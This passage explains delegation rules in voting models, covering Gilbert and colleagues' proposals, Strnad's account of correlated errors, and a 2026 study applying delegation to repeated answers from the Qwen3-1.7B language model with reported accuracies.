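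Gilbert and colleagues' safest remedy is to delegate only to neighbours who are better by a set margin after either signal. Nobody would then delegate in either of their examples, which avoids the loss in the first but misses the gain in the second. A more permissive rule also accepts neighbours who are much better after one signal and only slightly worse after the other. Suppose some of a voter's neighbours are at least 0.2 better after the first signal and at most 0.05 worse after the second, while others are the reverse. By choosing between the two kinds with equal probability, the voter raises the expected accuracy of their vote by at least 0.075 after either signal. The group still has to keep votes from concentrating. Voters also need to know how others would respond to a signal that hasn't arrived yet, and Gilbert and colleagues leave open how voters could learn this.

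Discussion before a vote can also correlate errors. Strnad describes voters' judgements as built from separate pieces of information, some of which several voters share. A piece that spreads much more easily than the rest can outweigh them. But if every piece reaches everybody, each voter can decide as well as the whole group could, and it no longer matters who holds the votes.

Repeated answers from a single language model are another case where errors are unlikely to be independent. For *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) sampled 128 answers from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. They treated each set of eight answers as one voter, which made 16 voters per question. The more a voter's eight answers agreed, the more of its vote it kept, and the rest went to voters with similar reasoning. The best single voter was right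 on 35.8% of the questions, a majority vote on 40.7% and delegation on 42.2%. At least one of the 16 voters was right on 44.7%, which is the most that any method of choosing among their answers could achieve. Delegation closed more than a third of the gap between majority voting and that limit. A fixed formula determined every delegation, so no equilibrium was involved.
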